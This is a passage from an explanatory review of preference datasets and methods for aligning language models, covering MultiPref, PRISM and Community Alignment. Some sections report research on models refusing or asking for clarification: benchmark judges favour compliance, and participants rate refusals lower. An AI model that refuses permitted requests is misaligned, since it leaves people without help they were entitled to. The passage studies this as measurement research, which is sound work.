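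The researchers found a similar preference on ambiguous requests. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. A developer may have good reasons for making a model ask first, but the model will score lower on the benchmark.

The researchers then used their rating-distribution model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. In six cases a model asked for clarification, and it lost the comparison in five of them. The researchers recommend that tests of general ability use only prompts on which people agree.

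### Disagreement as error

If one answer in each pair is truly better, every vote for the other is a mistake. Annotators wouldn't have to be very careless to produce MultiPref's level of disagreement. If each slipped at random on 12% of pairs, four annotators would disagree on about 40% of pairs. Most of those disputes would have one dissenter, and only about one in six would split 2–2. If people were evenly divided on every pair, about 43% of disputes would split 2–2. The share of even splits is a useful first check on whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from differing preferences, although annotators may slip more often on hard pairs, which would also produce more even splits.

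Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, developed a training method based on this view. It assumes that every pair has one correct preference and that each annotator reports it with some fixed probability, called their reliability. If p is the probability the model in training gives to the annotator's choice being correct, and R is the annotator's reliability, the confidence in that vote is

w = pR / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − R))

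Suppose that the model gives an annotator's choice a 30% chance of being correct. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, confidence in the vote is 0.79. With a reliability of 0.6, it falls to 0.39. The training loss for the vote is

loss = −w × ln(p) − (1 − w) × ln(1 − p)

When w is below 0.5, this loss favours the answer that the annotator rejected. After each batch, the method moves each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in their votes. The updated reliabilities affect the next round of training.

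Cao and colleagues applied the method to DPO, trained two models on MultiPref, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates below include a correction for length:

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

A second AI judge gave similar gains. Most of the 227 annotators ended up with reliabilities near 1, but some had much lower ones. This group of low scores appeared for both models and for every starting value from 0.80 to 0.99.

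The gains don't prove that the low-scoring annotators were careless, because the method measures reliability by agreement with a model trained mostly on other people's votes. In the earlier example, 60% of people always choose the longer answer and 40% always choose the shorter one. If the model looks only at length, everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9, and the model refits fully in each round, the minority's reliability falls to 0.14 after five rounds. By then most of the weight of their votes counts towards longer answers, although they never made a mistake. The effect would probably be smaller with a real language model, but in the same direction.

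Cao and colleagues also added known amounts of noise to copies of another dataset, and their estimates closely tracked the true error rates. The test confirms that the method can measure random errors, but it included no group with consistently different tastes.

It is also unclear how much the annotators' individual reliabilities contributed to the gains. On another dataset with no annotator information, the researchers treated all labels as if they came from one person. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than on MultiPref. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to labels that look doubtful, whoever gave them. Running the same single-annotator version on MultiPref would help to settle this.

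### Disagreement as information

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce split votes instead of correcting them. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score answer A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, four equally weighted models match a 3–1 vote for A if three of them score A higher. A developer could then train a separate language model on each reward model and let users choose between them, or show several answers side by side.

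The researchers measure error as the average squared difference between the two shares. They prove that a set of k models can always reach an error of 1/(4k) or less, so five models are enough for an error of 0.05. If a reward model can represent each annotator's preferences, one can draw k annotators at random and give their reward models equal weights. When a share q of people prefer answer A, the average error is q(1 − q)/k, which reaches its maximum of 1/(4k) at q = 0.5. The researchers also prove that dropping reward models that strongly disagree with most annotators loses only a limited amount of accuracy.

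The proof shows that a small set exists, but finding a perfect one is computationally hard. The researchers instead trained one reward model on the vote shares, trained the next on the remaining error, and readjusted all the weights after each addition. They did this with eight models on 9,413 MultiPref pairs, excluding tied judgements and reserving 532 prompts for testing.

Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that always picks the majority's answer, and adding more than about six helped little. But that baseline is easy to beat. A model that always picks one answer has an error of 0.25 on a 2–2 split, 0.0625 on a 3–1 vote and 0 on a unanimous one. Two equally weighted models that always disagree, and so always predict an even split, have errors of 0, 0.0625 and 0.25 in the same three cases. They would beat the single model on any dataset where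 even splits outnumber unanimous votes. A harder test would compare the set of models with one Bradley-Terry model that predicts the probability of each vote.

The reported average majority in MultiPref is also surprisingly small, at 63%. Even if all four annotators tossed coins, the larger side would average 69% of the votes. The researchers may have left tied judgements out of the vote counts but kept them in the total when calculating shares. Halpern and colleagues list 25% as a possible share, which suggests this because a majority could not be that small if every annotator picked a side. If so, some pairs look more divided than they were.

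The trained reward models rank answers differently partly because each one learns from the errors of those before it, so their differences don't show that each model represents a real group of people. Halpern and colleagues discard the annotators' identities and don't claim to identify the groups behind a split, which can't be done with anonymous votes.

### Careless annotators and consistent minorities

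Neither experiment can show how much of MultiPref's disagreement is error. Cao and colleagues' method produced models that an AI judge preferred, and Halpern and colleagues' method matched the split votes more closely. Both results could occur whether the dissenting annotators were careless or had different tastes.

The most direct test would be to show annotators the same pair again weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. People with a real preference should usually choose the same answer. Those who guess will often switch, and those who habitually press B will press it again and so choose the other answer. Reversing the order matters because MultiPref's votes lean strongly towards B.

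Researchers can also look for patterns in existing judgements. In 184 judgements, someone choosing at random would pick the shorter answer about 92 times, and usually between 79 and 105. Someone who picks it 147 times clearly tends to choose shorter answers. If researchers can predict an annotator's remaining votes better from their own earlier choices than from everyone else's, the dissent isn't just random error. The low-reliability annotators that Cao and colleagues identified would be a good group to test.

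Questions with checkable answers also help distinguish carelessness from taste, because a careless annotator will make mistakes on arithmetic too, while one who simply likes short answers should get the arithmetic right.

Written reasons are also useful, but Xu and colleagues cite research in which such reasons helped explain disagreements without always separating errors from legitimate differences. They give two examples from MultiPref. In the first, two answers to a request for blue cocktails differ mainly in style, since one begins with the recipes and the other with an introduction. In the second, the question is whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer says no, the other calls it an open question, and annotators disagreed about which was better. An annotator could give sensible reasons for either choice, and there is no accepted fact to check them against.

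Disagreement can also come from the task itself. Kovatchev (2025) therefore had people and language models label the same data in two formats, rating answers one at a time and choosing between answers. This design can help separate the effects of the annotators, the answers and the task format.

### Inferring the strength of a preference

A split vote may also mean that most people have only a weak preference. *ResponseRank* uses signals of preference strength, such as split votes, to train reward models. It sorts comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Response time is another possible signal, because people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks each person's response times separately.

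Suppose that an annotator decides quickly on one pair and slowly on another, and that the model gives the chosen answers leads of g₁ and g₂. The method adds an imaginary third comparison with a gap of 0, and the probability of the observed order is

P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

With a gap of 2 for the quick decision and 1 for the slower one, the probability is 49%. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 22%, so training favours a larger gap for the quick decision. The imaginary comparison also makes the model give each chosen answer the higher score. With only one real comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

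In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, response times didn't help. The researchers suggest the recorded times cover much more than the choice itself, because annotators also had to mark how strong their preference was, judge separate qualities and give reasons. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

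Agreement among the four annotators worked best, adding 3.0 points. With this signal, the method also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model. But it used four votes per pair instead of one, so it needed about 280 votes for every 100 the ordinary model used. Developers who already have several votes per pair can benefit from the method, but the experiment doesn't show that collecting them is cheaper than labelling more pairs once.

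### Choosing which pairs need people

MultiPref's creators used it to study which pairs need human annotators and which an AI model can label. *Diverging Preferences* suggests why this is difficult. The AI judge named a winner about as often on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so its choice of a winner is weak evidence that a pair doesn't need human annotators. A model that predicts disagreement could help choose pairs for human review, although current models would miss many disputes.

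*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to divide the work. To label a new pair, the system finds similar pairs that people have already judged and shows them to several language models as examples. Each model judges the new pair more than once, and the system combines the results. It stores these labels separately from the human ones. This produces more labels from limited human work, but if the people who judged the examples have similar tastes, the AI labels may spread those tastes across a much larger dataset.

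### What four votes can show

Four votes provide only a rough estimate of how a wider population would split. After a 3–1 result, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer the winning answer runs from 19% to 99%. Even if every share was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 19% chance that most people would prefer the losing answer. This table shows how often each result would occur for different populations, counting wins by either answer:

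| True share who prefer one answer | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 30% | 5% |

A 3–1 vote is common in all three populations, so researchers can't reliably tell from one whether a population is evenly divided or has only a small minority who disagree. The calculation treats the annotators as a random sample, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is greater. Estimating a 75% share to within 10 points would take about 72 people per pair, and groups that large are mostly found in safety datasets such as DICES. Researchers can still combine thousands of pairs to study broad patterns, such as whether annotators disagree more often about refusals than about recipes.

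Annotator numbers also can't replace group labels. The expert label can show whether graduates tend to share a preference, but not whether that preference is related to age, country or politics. The annotators were recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and had to be fluent in English, so even a clear minority view among them may be more or less common in the general public.

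## PRISM: linking ratings to the people who gave them

PRISM stores every rating with a profile of the person who gave it, so it provides the group labels that MultiPref lacks. According to the PRISM alignment project, its creators worried that early preference data came from a narrow group of crowdworkers, whose tastes then influenced models used by hundreds of millions of people. A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk at the University of Oxford therefore surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their lives, their values and what they want from a language model. Of these, 1,396 went on to have 8,011 live conversations with 21 models.

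These conversations produced 68,371 rated answers, or about 49 per person. The researchers released them for studying, testing and training models, although the licence on the models' answers forbids commercial use.

### Recruiting the participants

The researchers recruited all participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, the platform that also supplied MultiPref's annotators. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to be fluent in English, and the researchers tried to exclude people living abroad by requiring participants to live in the country where they were born.

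Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United States and Britain, where it matched age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers planned for 300 people in each country and ended up with 386 and 341, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions and Prolific refilled the places before the original participants came back. Elsewhere they set quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the rest. Even so, a few countries supply most of the participants in several regions:

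| Region of birth | Participants | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | – |
| Europe without Britain | 313 | At most 19 people from any country |
| Britain | 292 | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico 69, Chile 63 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia 65, New Zealand 64 |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa 91 |
| Asia | 60 | At most 9 people from any country |
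| Canada | 50 | – |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel 47 |

About 65% of participants are white and 59% have a degree. The census matching is rough because Prolific matches each trait separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but too few women over 65. When the researchers checked combinations of traits, they found too many white and middle-aged people in the American sample. They then drew smaller, better-balanced samples of 230 Americans and 243 Britons, which still contain too many white Americans and too few older Britons.

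The survey let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, which produced 264 different answers for ethnicity. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these into broad groups, but it made mistakes such as classifying "american" as white, so two researchers checked every label. Participants also wrote a few sentences about their principles in life and short instructions for how an AI model should behave.

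Such detailed profiles make participants easier to identify, especially in countries where only a handful took part. The researchers replaced names with ID numbers, checked the texts for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that a risk remains.

### Six conversations each

The researchers asked each participant for six conversations, two of each type. Some people lost count or had technical trouble, so the totals are uneven:

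| Type | What to talk about | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | 3,113 |
| Values | Something important to you or that represents your values, such as work, religion or family | 2,460 |
| Controversy | Something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree | 2,438 |

A dataset of everyday questions might contain few real differences of opinion, because most people would accept the same answer to a question about, for example, the capital of France. The values and controversy conditions steer people towards subjects they are more likely to disagree about, and the unguided condition provides a baseline. Participants chose their own topics and wrote their own prompts within each condition.

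Up to four randomly chosen models answered the first message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it, because participants might have used one answer's score as a reference point for the next. Unlike HelpSteer's annotators, participants received no definition of a good answer.

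The researchers preferred a slider to a simple choice because it records how strongly someone prefers an answer. It also shows whether all four answers were good or all four were bad. Anyone can turn ratings into comparisons afterwards, but not the reverse. But rating is harder than choosing, and two people may mean different things by the same slider position. The researchers later wrote that it might have been wiser to collect rankings as well.

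The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message, and the participant rated both. The two answers were similar, so the later ratings are higher and closer together. Most of the information about differences between models therefore comes from the first round.

The researchers gave all the models a standing instruction to keep their answers to around 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not have to read four long answers at a time. The models mostly did not keep to the limit, and their answers averaged 89 words. A separate technical cap cut some answers short. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people want from a long explanation or a detailed plan.

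### What people say they want

Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that a model's answers had certain qualities, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Quality | Average importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
| Well written | 87 | 16 |
| Safe | 80 | 25 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
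| Creative | 70 | 22 |
| Personalised | 68 | 25 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54 | 26 |

Nearly everyone wants helpful and factual answers, but people disagree about whether a model should share their values. In a free-text box, some participants asked for a model that sounds like a person, while others wanted one that never pretends to be human. One person wanted a model to reflect Western norms, and another wanted it to be sensitive to indigenous views.

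After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer had done on most of these qualities, and how much each quality had mattered when they chose it. Both ratings were only weakly correlated with people's survey answers.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* offers several explanations. People may find it hard to say in the abstract what they want, or may give the answer they think researchers expect. Someone who cares about safety may also have talked only about topics where it didn't come up, such as recipes, or found none of the four answers safe.

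Some of the weak correlation could also come from the measurements. When almost everyone rates factual answers as very important, those ratings vary too little to predict much about what people do later. A rating of how well an answer performed also depends on the model that wrote it, so it needn't match what the person considers important. The comparison with people's reasons for choosing is more informative, but those ratings also cluster near the top of the scale.

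For most qualities, participants' ratings of how well an answer did correlated strongly with their ratings of how much that quality mattered. People may choose answers for their strengths, or some participants may simply push every slider to the right. The exception was safety, where the correlation was much weaker, so people may notice that an answer is safe without choosing it for that reason.

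The ratings of refusals seem to support this, since answers containing refusal phrases scored about 9 points lower than otherwise similar answers. The researchers also report that when at least one model refused, participants chose an answer that wasn't a refusal 73% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants saw 3.75 first answers on average, and if one of them was a refusal, someone choosing at random would also avoid it about 73% of the time.

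### Who talks about what

In the first of PRISM's three studies, the researchers examined whether different people raise different subjects with a model. They converted each opening message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used clustering software to group similar messages. This produced 22 topics, including job searches, religion, recipes and abortion. About 30% of the messages fitted none of them.

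For each topic, a regression then estimated how much more likely one group was to raise it than a comparison group, such as women compared with men, when the other recorded traits and the type of conversation were the same. Across all topics, this gave 682 coefficients:

| | Coefficients | Significant at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Type of conversation | 44 | 37 (84%) |
| Age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region | 638 | 73 (11%) |

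The instructions had the larger influence. The controversy condition led to more messages about abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the values condition led to more about relationships, work and religion. In the unguided condition, people more often asked about popular culture, recipes and travel.

Identity is also related to topic choice, since more of the 638 regression coefficients are significant than the 6 or so expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants from nearly every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But the regressions explain just 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, and 11% at most. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable, because it is hard to predict who will raise a topic that makes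 up 2% of messages.

The regressions can't always isolate the trait responsible for a difference. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to ask about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% described themselves as Jewish. Nationality, religion or both could explain the difference. The timing probably mattered as well, since the researchers collected the data within three months of the 7 October 2023 attack.

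Opening messages can also hide differences between people. Supporters and opponents of abortion might both start by asking "What do you think about abortion?" and reveal their own views only later in the conversation.

### How the ranking moves

The researchers ranked all 21 models to find out whether different people prefer different ones. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each conversation type. They turned the first-round scores into pairwise results and counted a difference of up to 5 points as a tie.

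They then scored the models using Pairwise Rank Centrality, which can be pictured as a person moving from model to model. At each step, the person is offered a random challenger and switches to it with a probability equal to the share of match-ups it wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the person spends with it in the long run. If there were only two models and one won 60% of their match-ups, the person would spend 60% of the time with that model. Other ways of combining the ratings gave similar rankings, though some models in the middle changed position.

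*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* ranks Cohere's Command first, followed by Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Zephyr, an open model with only 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo came fifth and GPT-4 ninth. The Llama 2 models with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters came sixth and seventh, but the one with 13 billion came, oddly, eighteenth, so a technical problem may have affected its answers.

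The models' ranking varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, ranging from second to ninth across the three types. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern, ranging from sixth to thirteenth. The overall ranking depends partly on the researchers' decision to give each type equal weight.

The order also changed with region. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 2 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of regional preferences because the samples are small. When the researchers drew repeated random samples of 100 participants from the whole dataset, the top ten models changed places so much that no clear order remained. A group of 100 people provides only about 14 match-ups for each pair of models, and PRISM has 60 participants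 from Asia.

The researchers compared PRISM with Arena by applying the same method to 14 models that appear in both. They drew equal numbers of match-ups for each pair of models and repeated the draw 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr ranked significantly higher.

The two rankings may differ for several reasons. Arena's users ask more often for code and other practical help, whereas most of PRISM's conversations are about values or controversies. The participants and their reasons for taking part also differ. The 50-word instruction may also have hurt models that do best with longer answers, or that followed the instruction while others ignored it. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that a more diverse group of people would rank the models differently on Arena's own prompts.

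To see what raises a score, the researchers ran a regression on 30,049 first-round answers:

| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.8 |
| Refuses | −9.0 |
| Names itself or its maker | −3.6 |
| Says that it is an AI or has no opinions | −2.3 |

Longer responses still scored higher, despite the attempt to control length. A list also needs line breaks, so the coefficients for lists and line breaks have to be added together. Their sum puts a list 3.6 points below a single paragraph of the same length, and the list would need about 134 extra characters to make up the difference.

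All these features together explain only 6% of the variation in scores, but the regression compares scores across participants without adjusting for some people rating everything higher than others do. Such habits add to the variation without affecting which of four answers a person likes best, so the low figure doesn't show that style hardly affects people's choices. A regression that compared answers within each set of four would be a better test.

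### Who gets to choose

The third study examined how one group's choice of model affects everyone else. Ideally, the researchers would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback, but this was beyond the project's scope, so they let groups pick a favourite from the 21 existing models.

The researchers drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole American sample and its non-male, non-white and under-45 members. They measured welfare by the average rating people gave the model and by how often people chose it when it was among the answers. They repeated the exercise with the British sample and found broadly similar results.

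Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Restricting who was in the group usually led to worse choices for the people excluded. For example, groups of men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

Surprisingly, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better models for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. For any target level of average welfare, the white groups were at least as likely to pick a model that reached it. But they chose worse for non-white participants.

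A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 65% of people are white and that two models receive these average ratings:

| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 62 | 68.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 68.25 |

Model A is slightly better on average but worse for everyone who isn't white. A white group sees a 2-point lead for A and will choose it fairly reliably. A mixed group sees a lead of only 0.25 points, so chance differences between its members will often lead it to choose B. White groups will therefore choose A more often than mixed groups, which raises average satisfaction but leaves the minority worse off. The researchers don't say whether this happened in PRISM, but their result shows that a developer who checks only average satisfaction could miss harm to a minority.

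The size of that harm is uncertain because the same people's ratings were used both to choose the models and to judge those choices. A mixed group includes some of the non-white participants whose welfare the study measures, so its choice will partly fit chance variation in their ratings, which a white group's choice will not. Excluding a small group could therefore look harmful even if its tastes were the same as everyone else's. Having half the participants choose and the other half judge would remove this problem, but it would shrink samples that are already small. The differences may also come from what people talked about, since a group that asks more about religion may favour a model that handles religion well.

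The researchers also conclude that no single model can satisfy everyone. Even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually against three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four.

The 45% figure could arise whether people's tastes differ a great deal or not at all, so it doesn't prove that most people have a lasting preference for some other model. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, but the quality of each model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. In PRISM as a whole, Command won an average of 71% of its match-ups. If the best model beats each of three equal rivals 71% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four answers, it will come first about 45% of the time.

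To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the same person keeps choosing the same model. PRISM records who made each choice, but in the first round the average participant saw responses from any given model only once or twice.

### When two people rate the same answer

Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM has very few cases in which different people judged the same material. The researchers found 154 groups of nearly identical opening messages, containing about 560 messages, or 7% of the dataset. The three largest groups are greetings. Another group comes from 14 people who asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not.

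As on Arena, people who enter the same prompt usually get different answers. At least two people rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt in only 40 cases, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. In 44 other cases, a participant received identical answers from two or more models and gave them scores that differed by an average of 6 points and a median of 1.

These figures suggest that ratings vary far more between people than within one person. But participants who received identical answers saw them together on one screen, so they could easily give them matching scores. The same person might rate the answer quite differently on another day.

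Differences between people's ratings don't necessarily reflect their values, either. Eight participants typed "hello" and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. Cultural disagreement seems an unlikely explanation. The participants may have used the slider differently, or judged the greeting against the other answers on their screens.

Participants use the slider differently, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Suppose one participant rates two answers 90 and 80, and another rates them 40 and 30. The second person may be a strict marker, or the models may serve that person badly, and PRISM's data can't show which explanation is right. Subtracting each person's average rating would correct for strictness, but it would also hide a real complaint.

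Using raw or adjusted scores made almost no difference to the overall ranking. The choice matters more for the welfare study, where average ratings are meaningful only if a 70 means roughly the same to everyone. The study's second measure, how often people chose a model, doesn't rely on this assumption and led to similar conclusions.

For training, the safest approach is to convert each person's ratings into comparisons between answers to the same message. This loses some information about how strongly the person preferred one answer to another, but it doesn't assume that a score of 70 means the same thing from two different people. The ratings also carry participant ID numbers, and some researchers have since used PRISM to model individual differences.

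### Who and what is missing

PRISM includes a much wider range of people than earlier preference datasets, but all of them are internet users who do paid online tasks in English. About 99% of the text is in English. A Mexican participant who is fluent in English and works on Prolific may have quite different views from most Mexicans, and 69 such people can't represent the country. Even the census-matched samples aren't matched on income, education or politics.

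PRISM's paid participants also had different motives from ordinary users. They had to continue talking to whichever model they rated highest, so some may have favoured a provocative model because they expected a more entertaining conversation. A person who wants help with a real dispute at work might choose differently.

The models date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the leading ones. Their ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers can still use the ratings to study what different people like in an answer. Developers had already trained these models to follow instructions, and in many cases to be cautious, so participants could not choose kinds of answers that none of the 21 models would produce.

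## Community Alignment: changing which answers people choose between

Recruiting an even more diverse panel would not have given PRISM's participants a wider choice of answers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person would want a reply that draws on religious faith, while another would want secular advice about giving grief time. If all four candidate answers are secular, the religious person has to pick one of them, and that vote looks the same as a vote from someone who wanted secular advice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a dataset can have diverse participants and still offer them only a narrow range of opinions.

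Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset to deal with this problem. Before collecting it, they compared the range of people's preferences with the range of models' answers and tested a way to make candidate answers differ more.

### Two dimensions of values

The researchers needed a way to measure how answers differ in their values, and took two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel had looked for patterns in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud they are of their country, and so on. Two underlying dimensions accounted for much of the variation between cultures:

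| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | Religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride | Reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change |
| Survival or self-expression | Economic and physical security, less trust and tolerance of outsiders | Environmental protection, equality for women and minorities, a say in decisions |

Zhang and colleagues chose these dimensions after a smaller study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged prepared answers and wrote their own. The two dimensions divided participants more than the alternatives, gender roles and individualism versus collectivism. The researchers argue that a preference dataset should at least reveal differences as broad as these, though they don't claim that two scales can describe everyone's values.

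### What 15,000 people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, help with stage fright, or a chat while procrastinating. Each participant saw 20 of these prompts, each with four short answers.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers to each prompt. For three of them, the researchers instructed it to vary the values expressed, then chose by hand one answer from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two dimensions in the table, and the rest used the alternatives from the smaller study.

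Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries, scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely to both sides. The five distributions looked similar, so on everyday prompts these dimensions captured differences within countries but not between them.

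The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, because including that answer would have meant that many prompts had two answers from the same end of a dimension. But participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The scores therefore describe what people preferred only when they didn't choose the ordinary answer.

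Of the 20 prompts that an American saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. The ordinary answer received 61% of choices, and excluding those leaves about three choices to determine an average American's score on each dimension. Someone who picked at random three times could easily score far from the middle, so some of the spread in scores must be due to chance.

### What 21 models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and let them answer freely. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer expressed more secular-rational or self-expression values than the balanced answer that people had seen. In English, every model's answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.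 For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to an essay about Wikipedia stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one of the two dimensions.

However, a figure of about 41% could arise even if nobody had lasting values of this kind. If people choose at random among the three curated answers, someone with three choices on a dimension will score at or above the midpoint 63% of the time, and will do so on both dimensions 40% of the time. This assumes that the lowest model scores sit at the midpoint, and they are probably close to it, since nearly all the models' scores lie above it. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the models fail to serve. A more informative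 check would be whether people who choose traditional answers on half of their prompts also choose them on the other half.

The models' lean is better supported, because each model's score averages answers to every prompt. But the size of the lean depends on the judge, which had to place almost every answer on one side or the other. The judge's instructions describe secular-rational values partly as placing less emphasis on religion and authority, so a list of productivity tips that mentions neither could count as secular-rational. The judge was right 80% to 91% of the time on the curated answers, but the researchers had chosen those to have clearly different values.

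Researchers also disagree about how similar models' answers are in other respects. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that models were converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models fell into just two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer ideas, including sculptors, pickpockets, fires and trains.

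Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that the software used for such comparisons scores answers to the same prompt as similar even when they express different ideas. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is hard to tell how unusual the similarity between models' answers is. Community Alignment's survey doesn't provide these because its participants chose among prepared answers and did not write their own.

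### Asking for answers that differ

Most preference datasets draw candidate answers independently, so they can all make the same point. When the researchers asked GPT-4o four times to chat with someone who was procrastinating, it began every reply with "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

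The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. The researchers did this with a simple instruction to one model: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can make each one different from those before it. In the procrastinator example, GPT-4o's four replies offered, in order, human connection, a plan for the task, a challenge to work for five minutes, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

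The prompt doesn't mention religion, security or either of the two dimensions, but it greatly increased how often a set of four included the rarer values:

| Value | At least one in four ordinary answers | At least one in four with negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Drawing more ordinary answers would be an inefficient way to get the same coverage. If each ordinary answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of getting at least one traditional answer in four would mean a chance of about 4% for each answer. At that rate, it would take about 23 answers to raise the chance of getting at least one to 60%. The real number would probably be higher, because a model that gives a secular answer to a prompt once tends to do so again.

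Negatively correlated sampling still left out traditional answers on 40% of prompts and survival answers on 47%. Some prompts may have no sensible traditional answer, so complete coverage may not be the right goal.

### Can a model learn from these candidates?

To test whether the choice of candidate answers affects training, the researchers prepared three sets of answers to the opening prompts from PRISM. One contained ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, another contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers that Llama 3.3 70B produced with negatively correlated sampling. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing.

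GPT-4o then played a person who cares about a single value. For each prompt, it compared the four answers in pairs and chose the one that best expressed, for example, traditional values. The researchers repeated this for all four ends of the two dimensions and tried to teach each preference to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used four methods:

- prompt steering, which puts ten examples of chosen answers in the model's instructions
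- supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers
- DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers
- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the judge rewards new answers that the model writes during training

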